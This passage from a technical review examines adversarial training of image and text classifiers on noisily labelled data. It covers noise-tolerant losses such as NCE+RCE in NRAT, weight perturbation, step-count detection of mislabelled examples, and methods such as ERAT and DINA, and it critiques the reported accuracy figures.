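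Mean absolute error has this property. It is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, which equals 2 − 2p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of the label. Since the probabilities add up to one, the losses for all K labels add up to 2K − 2. With ten classes and 40% noise, the noisy loss is 0.8 + 0.556 · R(f), where R(f) is the loss on clean labels.

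The sum of cross-entropy over all possible labels, −Σ log p_k, depends on the classifier's prediction. With ten classes, it is 23.0 if each has a probability of 10%, and 61.2 if one has 99% and the others share the rest equally. Label noise therefore penalises confidence, as the random flips in *NoiLIn* do. A completely flexible classifier would still predict the most likely label for each image, but one that has to compromise between images may learn a different boundary.

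In *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) proved that every loss is the sum of a symmetric loss and a term that does not depend on the label. With K classes, symmetric noise at rate η shrinks only the symmetric part, by the factor 1 − ηK/(K − 1), so the label-independent term gains influence as the noise rate rises. In cross-entropy, this term penalizes confidence.

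Ghosh and colleagues compared mean absolute error with cross-entropy under standard training. Without added label noise, a small convolutional network reached 78.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with either loss. With 60% symmetric label noise, it reached 53.3% with mean absolute error and 30.8% with cross-entropy.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof concerns the average loss over all possible data, but a network trains on a fixed set of examples. If it memorises every label, including the wrong ones, its mean absolute error on that set is zero, the lowest possible value. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the result carries over to finite samples when the training set is large relative to the classifier's flexibility, but this gives little assurance for networks flexible enough to fit random labels.

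In practice, much of the benefit probably comes from the size of the gradients. The gradient of mean absolute error is 2p_y times the gradient of cross-entropy, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the label. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 1% for a cat mislabelled as a dog, the gradient is only 2% as large as it would be under cross-entropy. For a correct label with a probability of 90%, it is 1.8 times as large. Labels that contradict what the network has already learned therefore have little effect on its weights, which slows memorisation but need not stop it. With two newer robust losses, test accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises quickly and then stalls or falls (Hu and Ma, 2026, *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*).

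The same weighting slows learning from correct labels. At the start of training on 100 classes, the network gives every label a probability of about 1%, so every gradient is tiny. Lemire Paquin and colleagues measured 16.7% accuracy for mean absolute error on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, compared with 77.3% for cross-entropy. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) attributes this underfitting to the symmetry condition, which is too strict for the usual, easily minimised convex losses to satisfy. Lemire Paquin and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the only convex loss that satisfies it is linear in the network's scores.

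Tolerating asymmetric noise requires more assumptions. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the correct label is more likely than any particular wrong one, and that the loss for a single label is at most C/(K − 1), which holds for mean absolute error. They also assume that a classifier can reach zero loss on correct labels. Chen and colleagues point out that this last assumption is far from true for adversarial examples, since even the best CIFAR-10 models misclassify many of them.

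### How NRAT is built

NRAT keeps the structure of TRADES but replaces both terms. On the clean image, it uses the sum of two symmetric losses, a combination from *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020).

Normalised cross-entropy (NCE) divides the cross-entropy for the recorded label by the total for all labels:

NCE = log p_y / (log p_1 + … + log p_K)

A normalised loss divides the loss for the given label by the sum of the losses for all possible labels, so the normalised losses add up to 1. Reverse cross-entropy (RCE) swaps the roles of the prediction and the label in cross-entropy. This introduces the logarithm of zero, which RCE replaces with a fixed negative number −c. The resulting loss is c(1 − p_y), a multiple of mean absolute error, where p_y is the predicted probability of the given label.

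NCE alone tends to underfit, because it can fall without the label becoming any more probable. If a network gives "cat" 70% and spreads the other 30% evenly over nine classes, NCE is 0.0115. If nearly all of the 30% moves to "dog" and the other eight classes drop to one in a million each, NCE falls to 0.0032, although "cat" still has 70%. RCE falls only when the label's probability rises, so adding it trains the network to raise that probability. *Active Negative Loss* (2024) describes the pair as an "active" loss that raises the label's probability and a "passive" one that also lowers the others.

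Combining NCE and RCE works well under standard training. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Lemire Paquin and colleagues report 86.0% accuracy for NCE + RCE, 84.3% for mean absolute error and 69.7% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 with correct labels, the combination reaches 68.2% accuracy, so it avoids most of the underfitting.

The full NRAT loss is

NCE(h(x), y) + RCE(h(x), y) + β · ½ [ KL(h(x) ‖ h(x′)) + KL(h(x′) ‖ h(x)) ]

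with β = 6. TRADES uses only KL(h(x) ‖ h(x′)), which treats the two predictions differently. Chen and colleagues argue that averaging both directions suits noisy data better, because a network's prediction may be closer to the truth than the label is. But both distributions in this term are predictions, so the label does not appear in it. They also try to calculate how noise affects the term, and if one finishes that calculation, the noise rate cancels out.

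The two-way version changes how strongly the loss penalizes a drop in confidence. If the network gives "cat" 99% on the clean image and the attack reduces this to 50%, with "dog" taking the rest, the one-way divergence is 0.64 and the two-way average is 1.13. Switching to the two-way version therefore acts partly like increasing β.

Label noise similarly shifts the balance between the terms. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, the part of the loss that depends on the label is multiplied by 0.556, while the KL part stays the same. If the attack does not use the label, minimising the loss on noisy labels with β = 6 is equivalent to minimising it on correct labels with β = 10.8. Keeping the original minimiser would require lowering β to 3.3. Chen and colleagues tried β values of 4, 6, 8 and 10, and found that 6 worked best across noise rates.

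### Does the tolerance carry over to adversarial examples?

A loss that tolerates symmetric noise on clean images is not guaranteed to tolerate it in PGD-AT. The adversarial examples there depend on the labels, so the losses for different labels of the same image are computed on different perturbed inputs and need not add up to a constant, as the theorem requires. Chen and colleagues claim that the tolerance extends to adversarial examples because the theorem places no conditions on the inputs, which would be correct if the adversarial examples did not depend on the labels.

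The following derivation, which is original to this report, uses the case of two classes and mean absolute error to show what changes. For a given image, let p_min and p_max be the lowest and highest probabilities that the network gives to the true class anywhere in the box of allowed perturbations, and let Δ = p_max − p_min.

- If the label is correct, the worst-case loss is a = 2(1 − p_min).
- If the label is wrong, the attack looks for the point where the true class is most probable, and the worst-case loss is 2p_max.

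These add up to 2(1 + Δ) instead of the constant 2. The expected loss under noise is therefore

(1 − η) · a + η · [2(1 + Δ) − a] = (1 − 2η) · a + 2η(1 + Δ)

Without an attack, Δ is zero and the original theorem holds. With an attack, label noise adds a penalty on Δ, which a classifier can reduce by giving the same output for every input. For noise rates below one half, the best classifier for correct labels is still the best for noisy ones if its Δ is zero on all inputs, for example because it assigns probability one to the true class throughout every box. If no classifier is that robust, noise can change which classifier minimises the loss.

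Suppose cats and dogs are equally common. One classifier is certain and robustly right on 70% of inputs, but on the other 30% an attacker can move its prediction all the way from one class to the other. A second classifier always answers "cat". With correct labels, the first classifier has the lower average adversarial loss, 0.6 compared with 1.0. With 40% label noise, its loss rises to 1.16 while the second classifier's stays at 1.0, so the constant classifier now has the lower loss.

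Symmetric noise over many classes does much less harm. For K classes, the extra term 2ηΔ becomes 2ηD/(K − 1), where D is one minus the sum of each class's lowest probability in the box. With ten classes and 40% noise, a classifier like the useful one above beats a constant answer once it is robust on about 17% of inputs. The claim is therefore nearly right for symmetric noise on CIFAR-10. When labels swap only within pairs such as cat and dog, the two-class formula applies to each pair if the network gives the other classes almost no probability.

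Results for MART, which also applies the label to perturbed images, fit this pattern. When Chen and colleagues replaced MART's cross-entropy with NCE + RCE, its best accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 34.5% to 45.7% with 40% symmetric noise, but fell from 44.9% to 43.0% with 40% asymmetric noise. They attribute the fall to the lack of a zero-loss classifier, and both explanations may be partly right.

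As written, the NRAT loss prevents a wrong label from misdirecting the attack, because the attack maximises the KL term without using the label. In the main experiments, however, Chen and colleagues built the perturbations with ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy of the noisy label, so a wrong label could still misdirect the attack. When they used their own loss for the attack, the best AutoAttack accuracy rose from 49.0% to 52.9% with 40% symmetric noise, and the last-epoch AutoAttack accuracy rose from 37.4% to 40.1% with 40% asymmetric noise.

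### Results with wrong labels

The table shows accuracy in percent under AutoAttack, at the best and last epochs, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. TRADES-APL is TRADES with NCE + RCE in place of cross-entropy and the original KL term.

| Noise | TRADES | TRADES-APL | NRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 → 54.8 | 46.4 → 48.5 | 46.3 → 47.3 |
| 20% symmetric | 54.7 → 38.0 | 54.9 → 49.4 | 55.4 → 48.7 |
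| 40% symmetric | 45.7 → 24.5 | 47.0 → 44.1 | 49.0 → 47.2 |
| 20% asymmetric | 50.7 → 48.1 | 51.7 → 45.8 | 53.1 → 48.6 |
| 40% asymmetric | 47.7 → 38.9 | 48.9 → 38.5 | 49.6 → 37.4 |

NRAT helps most late in training with symmetric noise. At 40% noise, it ends training with 47.2% robust accuracy, compared with 24.5% for TRADES, and its natural accuracy is also much higher (75.9% against 60.2%). Most of the robustness gain comes from the NCE + RCE loss, since TRADES-APL, which also uses it, reaches 44.1%. With early stopping, NRAT's lead over TRADES shrinks to 3.3 points.

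With correct labels, NRAT reaches 46.3% robust accuracy at its best epoch, compared with 54.8% for TRADES, while natural accuracy is about the same. On data with few wrong labels, NRAT may therefore produce a less robust model than TRADES.

Asymmetric noise removes most of NRAT's advantage. NRAT still has the highest accuracy of the three at its best epoch, but at 40% noise it ends training slightly below TRADES. The weakness is clearer on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3. With 40% symmetric noise, NRAT reaches 99.4% natural accuracy and 98.6% under AutoAttack, almost the same as with correct labels. With 40% asymmetric noise, these figures drop to 82.9% and 69.9%, which suggests that the network learned some of the swapped labels. People also tend to confuse similar classes when labelling, so the symmetric results probably overstate how well NRAT would perform on real data.

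Chen and colleagues also tried NRAT on a million computer-generated images with an unknown noise rate. Compared with an existing method for such data, it raised the best natural accuracy on held-out images from 77.4% to 82.7% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged (49.0% against 49.4%).

### Adding weight perturbation

NRAT with symmetric noise still loses robust accuracy late in training, so Chen and colleagues combined it with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which works as follows for each batch of images:

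1. Build the adversarial examples as usual.
2. Shift the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on these examples, by an amount proportional to the size of the weights.
3. Calculate the gradient at the shifted weights and use it to update the original ones.

The network therefore has to find weights for which the loss stays low when they shift slightly. Memorising a label may depend on precise weight values, in which case a small shift would undo it and training would gain little from it. The table compares accuracy under AutoAttack at the best and last epochs.

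| Noise | NRAT | NRAT with AWP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 55.4 → 48.7 | 57.8 → 54.5 |
| 40% symmetric | 49.0 → 47.2 | 60.7 → 56.6 |
| 20% asymmetric | 53.1 → 48.6 | 62.2 → 60.4 |
| 40% asymmetric | 49.6 → 37.4 | 58.4 → 56.1 |

The late drop under 40% asymmetric noise shrinks from 12.2 to 2.3 points. This is believable because Li, Yu and colleagues found that AWP also nearly removes robust overfitting on correct labels.

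The scores are too high to take at face value. In the model list that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with *RobustBench*, the best network of about the size of a ResNet-18 reaches 58.5% under AutoAttack, and it was trained with 100 million generated images. The best plain ResNet-18 trained without such images reaches 52.5%. AWP reaches 56.2% there with a much larger network and correct labels. A score of 62.2% for a ResNet-18 trained on swapped labels would beat all of these. Oddly, robust accuracy with AWP rises from 57.8% to 60.7% when the symmetric noise doubles.

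### Other figures that need caution

The TRADES figure of 54.8% on correct labels is also doubtful, and NRAT's apparent disadvantage on those labels depends on it. Croce and colleagues list 53.1% for TRADES with a much larger network, and Li, Yu and colleagues measured 46.8% at the last epoch with a ResNet-18. Chen and colleagues report the same AutoAttack score for TRADES at the best and last epochs, to two decimal places, although its accuracy under PGD falls by more than four points between them. At the last epoch, the AutoAttack score is even higher than the accuracy under a simpler 20-step attack (53.9%). NRAT may therefore be much less than eight points behind TRADES on correct labels, or not behind at all.

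Chen and colleagues report that PGD-AT with NCE + RCE has natural accuracy below 30% and robust accuracy above 60%. They leave the variant out of their tables and describe the cause as an open question. A correct attack can't produce these numbers, because robust accuracy can't exceed natural accuracy. The unperturbed image is always within the budget, so any image that the network already misclassifies also counts as a failure under attack.

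For at least 30% of the test images, the attack must have turned a wrong prediction into a right one, possibly because PGD uses the label to calculate each perturbation and can leave traces of the label in it. A network trained only on perturbed images might learn to recognise these traces and do badly on clean images, which lack them. Counting only images that the network also classifies correctly without a perturbation would bring the robust accuracy below 30%.

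### Seeking both kinds of robustness from the loss alone

*rSDNet* uses no min-max training. It replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on the S-divergence, a family of measures of the difference between two probability distributions, and aims to resist both wrong labels and adversarial perturbations. Apart from a constant, the loss for one example is

(1/A) · [ Σ p_k^(A+B) − ((A + B)/B) · p_y^B ]

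where A and B are positive numbers that the user chooses indirectly through two tuning parameters. With A = 1, the loss approaches cross-entropy as B goes to zero, and with A = B = 1 it is the squared error. Compared with cross-entropy, the pull of a label on the network is proportional to p_y^B. For B = 0.55, this weight is 0.94 for a label with a probability of 90% and 0.08 for one with 1%, so improbable labels count for less, as they do with mean absolute error.

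The loss is not symmetric, so the theorem of Ghosh and colleagues does not apply exactly. *rSDNet* instead proves an upper limit on the extra loss that symmetric noise can cause. With ten classes, 40% noise and A = B = 0.55, the limit is 0.83. This is more than a third of the difference in loss between a perfect classifier and one that assigns every class a probability of 10%, so the guarantee is loose.

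The results with label noise are better than this limit suggests. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, one setting of the loss reached 84.7% accuracy with 40% symmetric noise, compared with 65.5% for cross-entropy. A 2018 loss that interpolates between cross-entropy and mean absolute error reached 86.0%. On CIFAR-10, the S-divergence setting with the highest accuracy at 40% noise (53.9%) reached only 36.9% at 10% noise, which suggests that some training runs failed.

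The evidence on adversarial attacks is much weaker. All the attacks were on MNIST, with these settings:

| Attack | Setting |
|---|---|
| FGSM (one gradient step) | ε = 0.3 |
| PGD | ε = 0.3, up to 100 steps of 0.01 |
| Carlini–Wagner | learning rate 0.01, no fixed ε |
| DeepFool | overshoot 0.02, no fixed ε |

The last two search for a small perturbation that changes the prediction. The paper calls all four attacks white-box, meaning that the attacker has full access to the network. But the experiment attacked a separate small network with a single hidden layer. It trained the classifiers on the resulting images and tested them on images from the same attack on the same network. The experiment did not test attacks on the classifiers themselves, which could exploit the classifiers' own weaknesses.

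Even in this mild test, the new loss made hardly any difference. On images from the PGD attack, accuracy was 99.5% with cross-entropy and 99.6% with the best S-divergence setting. Both exceed the 98.2% that cross-entropy reaches on clean digits after ordinary training, so the perturbations seem to have made the digits easier to classify, perhaps because they carry traces of the label. The cross-entropy network trained on PGD images scored only 65.2% on clean digits. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, each method's accuracy was the same on clean and attacked images to four decimal places, which suggests that the attack barely changed the images.

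These tests also can't rule out gradient masking, which occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. PGD then fails and the network looks robust, but an attack that searches differently still succeeds. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence from their leaderboard because they often work only by masking gradients: defences whose gradients are generally zero, defences that make random choices when classifying an image, and defences that run an optimisation for each image. The S-divergence networks belong to none of these groups, but a network can also mask its gradients by becoming extremely confident.

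A proper check would attack each trained network directly, with AutoAttack as well as PGD. A random search that succeeds where PGD fails would suggest gradient masking, as would accuracy that stays high even when the perturbation budget is large enough to turn any image plain grey. *rSDNet* reports no such check. Its theoretical result about inputs is not a substitute, because it concerns how a tiny share of unusual training images affects the network's weights, not perturbations of test images. The paper also tests label noise and attacks in separate experiments, so none of its networks was both trained on noisy labels and attacked.

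## Finding mislabelled examples during adversarial training

A loss function that tolerates wrong labels does not identify them. An algorithm that finds the mislabelled examples could drop them, correct their labels, or keep the images and ignore the labels. Adversarial training offers a way to look for these examples, because they are easy to attack when a robust network has not fitted their wrong labels.

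### Counting the steps of an attack

Zhu and colleagues count how many PGD steps it takes before the network stops predicting the given label. They call this count κ and take the procedure from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), who introduced it in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*:

1. Start at the clean image with κ = 0.
2. If the network predicts the given label at the current point, add 1 to κ.
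3. Take one PGD step to raise the loss for the given label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps.

For CIFAR-10, K is 10, the step size is 0.007 and the budget is 0.031, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. κ is 0 if the network predicts a class other than the given label for the clean image, and 10 if it predicts the given label at every step.

For example, let the margin be the network's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other class. Suppose each of the first four steps lowers the margin by 0.7, and the fifth lowers it by 0.3 and moves every colour value to the limit the budget allows. Later steps then change nothing.

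| Image | Given label | Margin at the start | Margin under attack | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | cat | 4.0 | never below 0.9 | 10 |
| Curled-up cat | cat | 1.5 | 0.8, 0.1, −0.6 | 3 |
| Cat, wrong label not fitted | dog | −2.0 | negative throughout | 0 |
| Cat, wrong label barely fitted | dog | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Cat, wrong label fully fitted | dog | 4.0 | never below 0.9 | 10 |

κ is only a rough measure of distance from the boundary, since the attack can reach the edge of the budget in five steps. This may be why Zhu and colleagues found few test images with a κ of 7 to 9 and many with 10.

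The main weakness of κ, shown in the last row of the table, is that it can help only before the network has memorised the wrong labels. Once a network has fitted a wrong label throughout the box of allowed perturbations, κ is as high as for a correct label. TRADES fitted nearly all random labels on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step attack, so κ would be useless there.

### Is the count better than the loss?

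Most methods for finding wrong labels use the loss, because networks tend to fit correct labels first. Zhu and colleagues compared the loss with κ at five points during adversarial training, plotting the density of each measure for correctly and wrongly labelled examples. With 20% symmetric noise, both measures separated the two groups, but κ did so more clearly. With 40% pair-flipping noise, the two groups' losses overlapped heavily, while κ still separated the groups well.

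A simple calculation suggests why the loss is less useful for finding wrong labels under pair-flipping noise than under symmetric noise. Suppose 40% of cat images are labelled "dog", and the network has learned only the average label for cats. It then gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, so the loss is 0.51 for a correct label and only slightly higher, 0.92, for a wrong one. Under 40% symmetric noise, each wrong class gets only about 4.4%, so the loss for a wrong label is 3.1, which is much easier to distinguish from 0.51. In the pair-flipping case, κ still separates the two groups. The network predicts "cat" for all these images, so κ is 0 for every wrong label and at least 1 for every correct one.

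However, the plots probably exaggerate κ's advantage. Zhu and colleagues rescaled both measures to the range 0 to 1. If one image has a loss of 14, rescaling turns a loss of 0.7 into 0.05 and squeezes most of the other losses into a narrow band. This changes how the plot looks, but not how well a threshold on the loss separates wrong labels from correct ones. κ is also 0 for every image whose label the network contradicts, whereas the loss can still rank these images. Zhu and colleagues do not report the standard comparison, the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one.

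### The robust annotator

Zhu and colleagues used κ to build what they call a robust annotator, a network that labels new images even if an attacker has perturbed them. They trained a large network (a Wide ResNet) for 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise. It trains with ordinary PGD-AT until epoch 40. From then on, the algorithm checks every example in each batch of 128, and replaces the label with the network's own prediction for the clean image if two conditions hold:

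- κ is below 2.
- The loss is among the largest 20% in the batch, or about 26 images.

The algorithm then attacks the image using the new label and updates the network as usual.

As written, the condition on κ has almost no effect. If κ is 1, the network already predicts the given label for the clean image, so replacing the label with the prediction changes nothing. The label can change only when the network predicts a different one, and κ is then 0 except in rare cases where the attack happens to restore the given label. The annotator therefore relabels images that have a large loss and a prediction that differs from the given label, which it could do without counting steps. The 20% cut-off also matches the noise rate that Zhu and colleagues injected, and users of real data would have to estimate that rate.

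Zhu and colleagues tested the annotator by perturbing a growing share of the CIFAR-10 test images with twenty-step PGD. A network given standard training on clean labels was the most accurate when no images were perturbed, but its accuracy fell sharply once the share passed 20%, and its labels were completely unreliable when every image was perturbed. The robust annotator still did better than plain PGD-AT with the same noisy labels. They published these results only as curves. When at least 60% of the images were perturbed, the adversarially trained networks, including one trained on correct labels, had accuracies between roughly 51% and 66%, so the gain from relabelling was modest.

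They also used κ to estimate how much to trust a network's label for a new image. In samples of 2,000 test images, the label was more often correct when the attack needed more steps to change it. This is probably a better use of κ than relabelling, because it uses the whole range of values.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) object in *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training* that an imperfect classifier can introduce new errors when it relabels images. It might mistake a curled-up cat for a dog, for instance, and replace the correct label. Relabelling also can't help with an image that belongs to none of the classes.

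### Methods that favour examples near the boundary

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues introduced κ for nearly the opposite purpose. They argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every perturbed example, so training should concentrate on the examples that are easiest to attack. Their method, geometry-aware reweighting, multiplies each example's adversarial loss by a weight such as

w = ½ · [1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))]

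and then rescales the weights in each batch to add up to one. The constant λ shifts the point at which the weight starts to fall. With λ = 0 and K = 10, the weight before rescaling is almost 1 for κ = 0, 0.98 for κ = 3, 0.5 for κ = 5 and 0.00005 for κ = 10.

With the original CIFAR-10 labels and a Wide ResNet, the method raised PGD-AT's best accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 52.0% to 57.8%, while natural accuracy fell from 86.9% to 85.8%. Robust accuracy at the last epoch rose from 46.7% to 53.8%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does less well against some other attacks, so the PGD results may overstate the gain.

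Geometry-aware weights could favour mislabelled examples. Suppose that, of 100 training images, 20 have wrong labels that differ from the network's predictions (κ = 0), 20 are correctly labelled but easy to attack (κ = 3), and 60 are correctly labelled and hard to attack (κ = 10). With equal weights, the mislabelled images have 20% of the total weight. With geometry-aware weights, they have about 50%, and the 60 hard-to-attack images together have less than 0.01%.

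Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mention that one could discard misclassified examples far from the boundary as outliers, but they chose not to consider outliers and gave all misclassified examples large weights. Their method trains with equal weights for the first 30 epochs, and this delay might make the problem worse under label noise. By then the network has learned enough that its predictions contradict many of the wrong labels, so those examples would receive large weights as soon as the reweighting begins.

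*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) also favours examples near the boundary, but to save computing time. Its algorithm attacks only a quarter of each batch and trains on the other images unperturbed. It chooses which images to attack at random, with probability proportional to 1/|margin|, so an image with a margin of 0.5 is eight times as likely to be chosen as one with a margin of 4 or −4.

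This algorithm would treat wrong labels differently than geometry-aware reweighting does. If the network confidently predicts a class other than an image's label, the image has a large negative margin, so the algorithm would rarely attack it. As the network memorises the label, the margin rises through zero, and the algorithm would select the image most often just as the network is about to fit the wrong label. Mislabelled images would also affect training when the algorithm does not select them, because the loss includes the unperturbed version of every image, and standard training fits wrong labels easily.

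On CIFAR-10 with the original labels, Ye and colleagues report 40.3% accuracy under forty-step PGD, compared with 38.0% for full PGD-AT and 30.2% for attacking a random quarter of each batch. Training took 199 minutes instead of 256. The PGD-AT result is far below the roughly 50% that other papers report under twenty-step PGD at the same budget, so the comparison may not hold for a well-trained baseline. A variant that chooses images whose gradients agree with the batch average reached 32.2%, but it might be safer with noisy labels because the gradient from a wrong label often points away from the average.

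No published experiment appears to have measured how much weight either method gives to mislabelled examples, so the conflict is still only inferred from the formulas. Hu and colleagues do include geometry-aware reweighting in a comparison with label noise. MART also provides indirect evidence, since it too gives more weight to examples with improbable labels. In Chen and colleagues' tests with 40% symmetric noise, models trained with MART were less robust at the end of training than those trained with PGD-AT.

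Hu and colleagues propose a method that avoids both extremes. It ranks the perturbed examples by loss, ignores the m largest losses because they may come from wrong labels, and ignores the smallest because those examples are already easy. In the batch of 100 images, ignoring the 20 largest losses and the 60 smallest would leave the 20 correctly labelled images that are easy to attack, if the mislabelled images had the largest losses. Choosing m well requires a good estimate of the noise rate.

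### Telling rare examples from wrong ones

Mislabelled images can have a low κ, but so can correctly labelled images that are unusual, such as one of a curled-up cat. Zhu and colleagues looked at CIFAR-10 and MNIST images with different κ values. Those with a high κ were typical and easy to recognise, while those with a low κ included mislabelled images, a deer against a confusing background and an oddly shaped 8.

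This confusion matters most when few labels are wrong. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong labels and 10% of correct ones. In a training set of 50,000 images with 40% noise, 84% of the flagged labels are wrong. With 3.3% noise, the average that Lin, Krever and colleagues cite for common benchmarks, only 21% are. Dropping the flagged examples would remove about 1,300 mislabelled images and 4,800 correctly labelled ones. Many of the correctly labelled images removed would be rare ones, which help natural accuracy but can reduce robustness.

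Using the loss to find mislabelled examples causes the same problem in standard training. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Filtering*, point out that keeping only examples with a small loss also discards correctly labelled ones near the boundary. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *HamBR*, argue that label noise makes this worse by blurring the classes together in the network's features, so that hard examples overlap with mislabelled ones. They therefore try to separate the classes again by generating artificial points in the gaps between them and training the network to keep real examples away from those points.

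Changes during training may distinguish difficult examples from mislabelled ones better than a single measurement. Self-Filtering stores the network's past predictions for each example and looks for examples whose predictions fluctuate. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) tracks the gap between the network's confidence in the given label and its confidence in each other class. A correctly labelled image of a curled-up cat and a mislabelled image of a cat might have the same loss at epoch 10. As the network learns more about cats, its confidence in "cat" should rise for both, which supports the first image's label and contradicts the second's. *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (2021) uses the history of each example's margin, and aims to give difficult examples more weight and mislabelled ones less.

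These methods were designed for standard training. Under adversarial training, the network is slow to fit both rare and mislabelled examples, so their loss histories may look more alike. One could test this by recording κ at every epoch instead of the loss.

### ERAT and training data with two kinds of corruption

*Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combines the detection of wrong labels with adversarial training, but with a different goal, high accuracy on clean test images. Its method, ERAT, is for training sets in which some labels are wrong and an attacker has also added small perturbations to the images, which can make a network trained on them fail on clean images.

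After a short warm-up, it repeats four steps in every epoch.

ERAT scores each example by the squared distance between the network's probabilities and the one-hot label. Suppose the network gives the recorded label, "dog", a probability of 40%. The score is 0.72 if "cat" gets the other 60%, but only 0.40 if the other nine classes share it equally. Cross-entropy is 0.92 in both cases. A label is therefore more suspect under this score when the network clearly favours one alternative. ERAT provisionally accepts labels whose scores are no higher than the average.

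**Class rebalancing.** The network tends to be most confident about easy or common classes, so accepting the lowest scores could leave other classes with almost no labels. ERAT keeps the total number of accepted labels the same but divides them among the classes in proportion to (1 − S)^0.1, where S is a class's average score among the labels accepted in the previous epoch. For example, two classes with average scores of 0.1 and 0.6 get 52% and 48% of their combined total, compared with 69% and 31% if the exponent were 1.

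ERAT uses semi-supervised training. It discards the labels it does not accept but keeps the images. It then uses the network's prediction for a lightly altered copy of each image as the target for strongly altered and perturbed copies.

The type of perturbation an attacker will use is unknown, so ERAT picks one of two types at random at each step. One type limits the change to each colour value, and the other limits the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. Training on CIFAR-10 took 17.8 hours with this method, compared with 28.1 hours when every image received all the perturbations.

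The table shows natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over seven ways of perturbing the training images. In the first column, 60% of labels are wrong and the errors depend on the image. In the second, the noise is symmetric.

| Method | Image-dependent noise | Symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 14.8% | 58.3% |
| ERAT | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| ERAT with cross-entropy as the score | 72.5% | 77.6% |
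| ERAT without class rebalancing | 10.5% | 81.8% |
| ERAT without selecting labels | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| ERAT without adversarial training | 37.9% | 40.6% |

The image-dependent noise gave one class 27,634 of the 50,000 labels and no other class more than 4,542, so without rebalancing the network does about as well as guessing. With symmetric noise, which leaves the classes nearly equal in size, rebalancing adds only about three points.

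None of these figures measures resistance to attacks on test images. The experiments use AutoAttack only as one way to perturb the training set. With clean images and correct labels, ERAT reaches 93.8% natural accuracy. Networks that are robust at 8/255 usually score much lower, often between 80% and 87% in the experiments described so far, so ERAT's robustness may be limited. Running AutoAttack on the trained networks would show whether it is.

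The second term of TRADES does not use the label, so a training algorithm could drop the first term for examples with suspicious labels and keep the second. A rare, correctly labelled image would still contribute to robustness even if the algorithm flagged its label as suspicious.

### DINA and text

In *DINA*, Chuang, Huang and Li (2025) apply both defences to text and do evaluate attacks on new inputs. Their system filters Chinese chat messages in online games. Advertisers evade such filters by replacing characters with similar-looking ones that players can still read. The training labels are also unreliable, which Chuang and colleagues attribute partly to annotators who feared for their jobs and deliberately mislabelled messages.

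*DINA* has four stages:

1. Train several weak classifiers on different parts of the noisy data.
2. Combine their predictions, as if they were several annotators, to produce new labels.
3. Train the main classifier on selected messages with DivideMix, an existing method in which two networks sort examples by loss into probably correct and probably wrong, and each trains on the other's sorting.
4. Train the main classifier further on messages in which an attack has replaced some of the words or characters.

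The training set had 394,681 messages, 8% of them spam. Two experts checked the labels of 1,000 test messages, half of them spam. The baseline was BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on the noisy labels without any defence.

| Attack on the test messages | BERT | *DINA* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 90.3% |
| Random replacements | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| BERT-Attack (replacements chosen to mislead) | 79.8% | 86.2% |

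*DINA* is more accurate in every row, but most of its lead under BERT-Attack comes from its higher accuracy on unaltered messages. The attack lowers its accuracy by 4.1 points and the baseline's by 3.7, a difference well within the sampling error for 1,000 messages. It is clearly more robust to random replacements, losing 0.2 points compared with the baseline's 3.3. Chuang and colleagues do not compare the full system under attack with a version that stops after the third stage, so the benefit of adding adversarial training to the cleaned labels is uncertain.

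### Cleaning the labels first

*DINA* deals with the wrong labels before it starts adversarial training. For images, it would be simpler to follow the same order by finding the wrong labels with an ordinary network, removing them, and then running unmodified PGD-AT or TRADES. Training the ordinary network takes little computation by comparison, because ten-step PGD-AT needs about eleven gradient calculations for every one in standard training.

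Li, Fan and colleagues offer a method for the first step that works even after a network has memorised the wrong labels. Their label-swap audit uses the gradient of each example's loss with respect to some of the network's weights. It ignores the signs and divides by the total, which leaves a pattern of where the example would change the network. For a cat labelled "dog", the audit proceeds as follows:

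1. Compute the pattern with the label "dog" and compare it with the average pattern of every class.
2. Find the most similar class other than "dog", for example "cat".
3. Compute the pattern again with the label "cat".
4. Flag the example if the new pattern fits "cat" better than the old one fits "dog", in each case relative to the best competing class.

The method still works after the network has memorised a wrong label because dividing by the total cancels the gradient's factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the given label. When the network becomes 99.9% certain that an image of a cat is a "dog", this factor shrinks to 0.001, so the loss and the size of the gradient look like those of a correct label. The pattern left after the division can still show that the image has the features of a cat.

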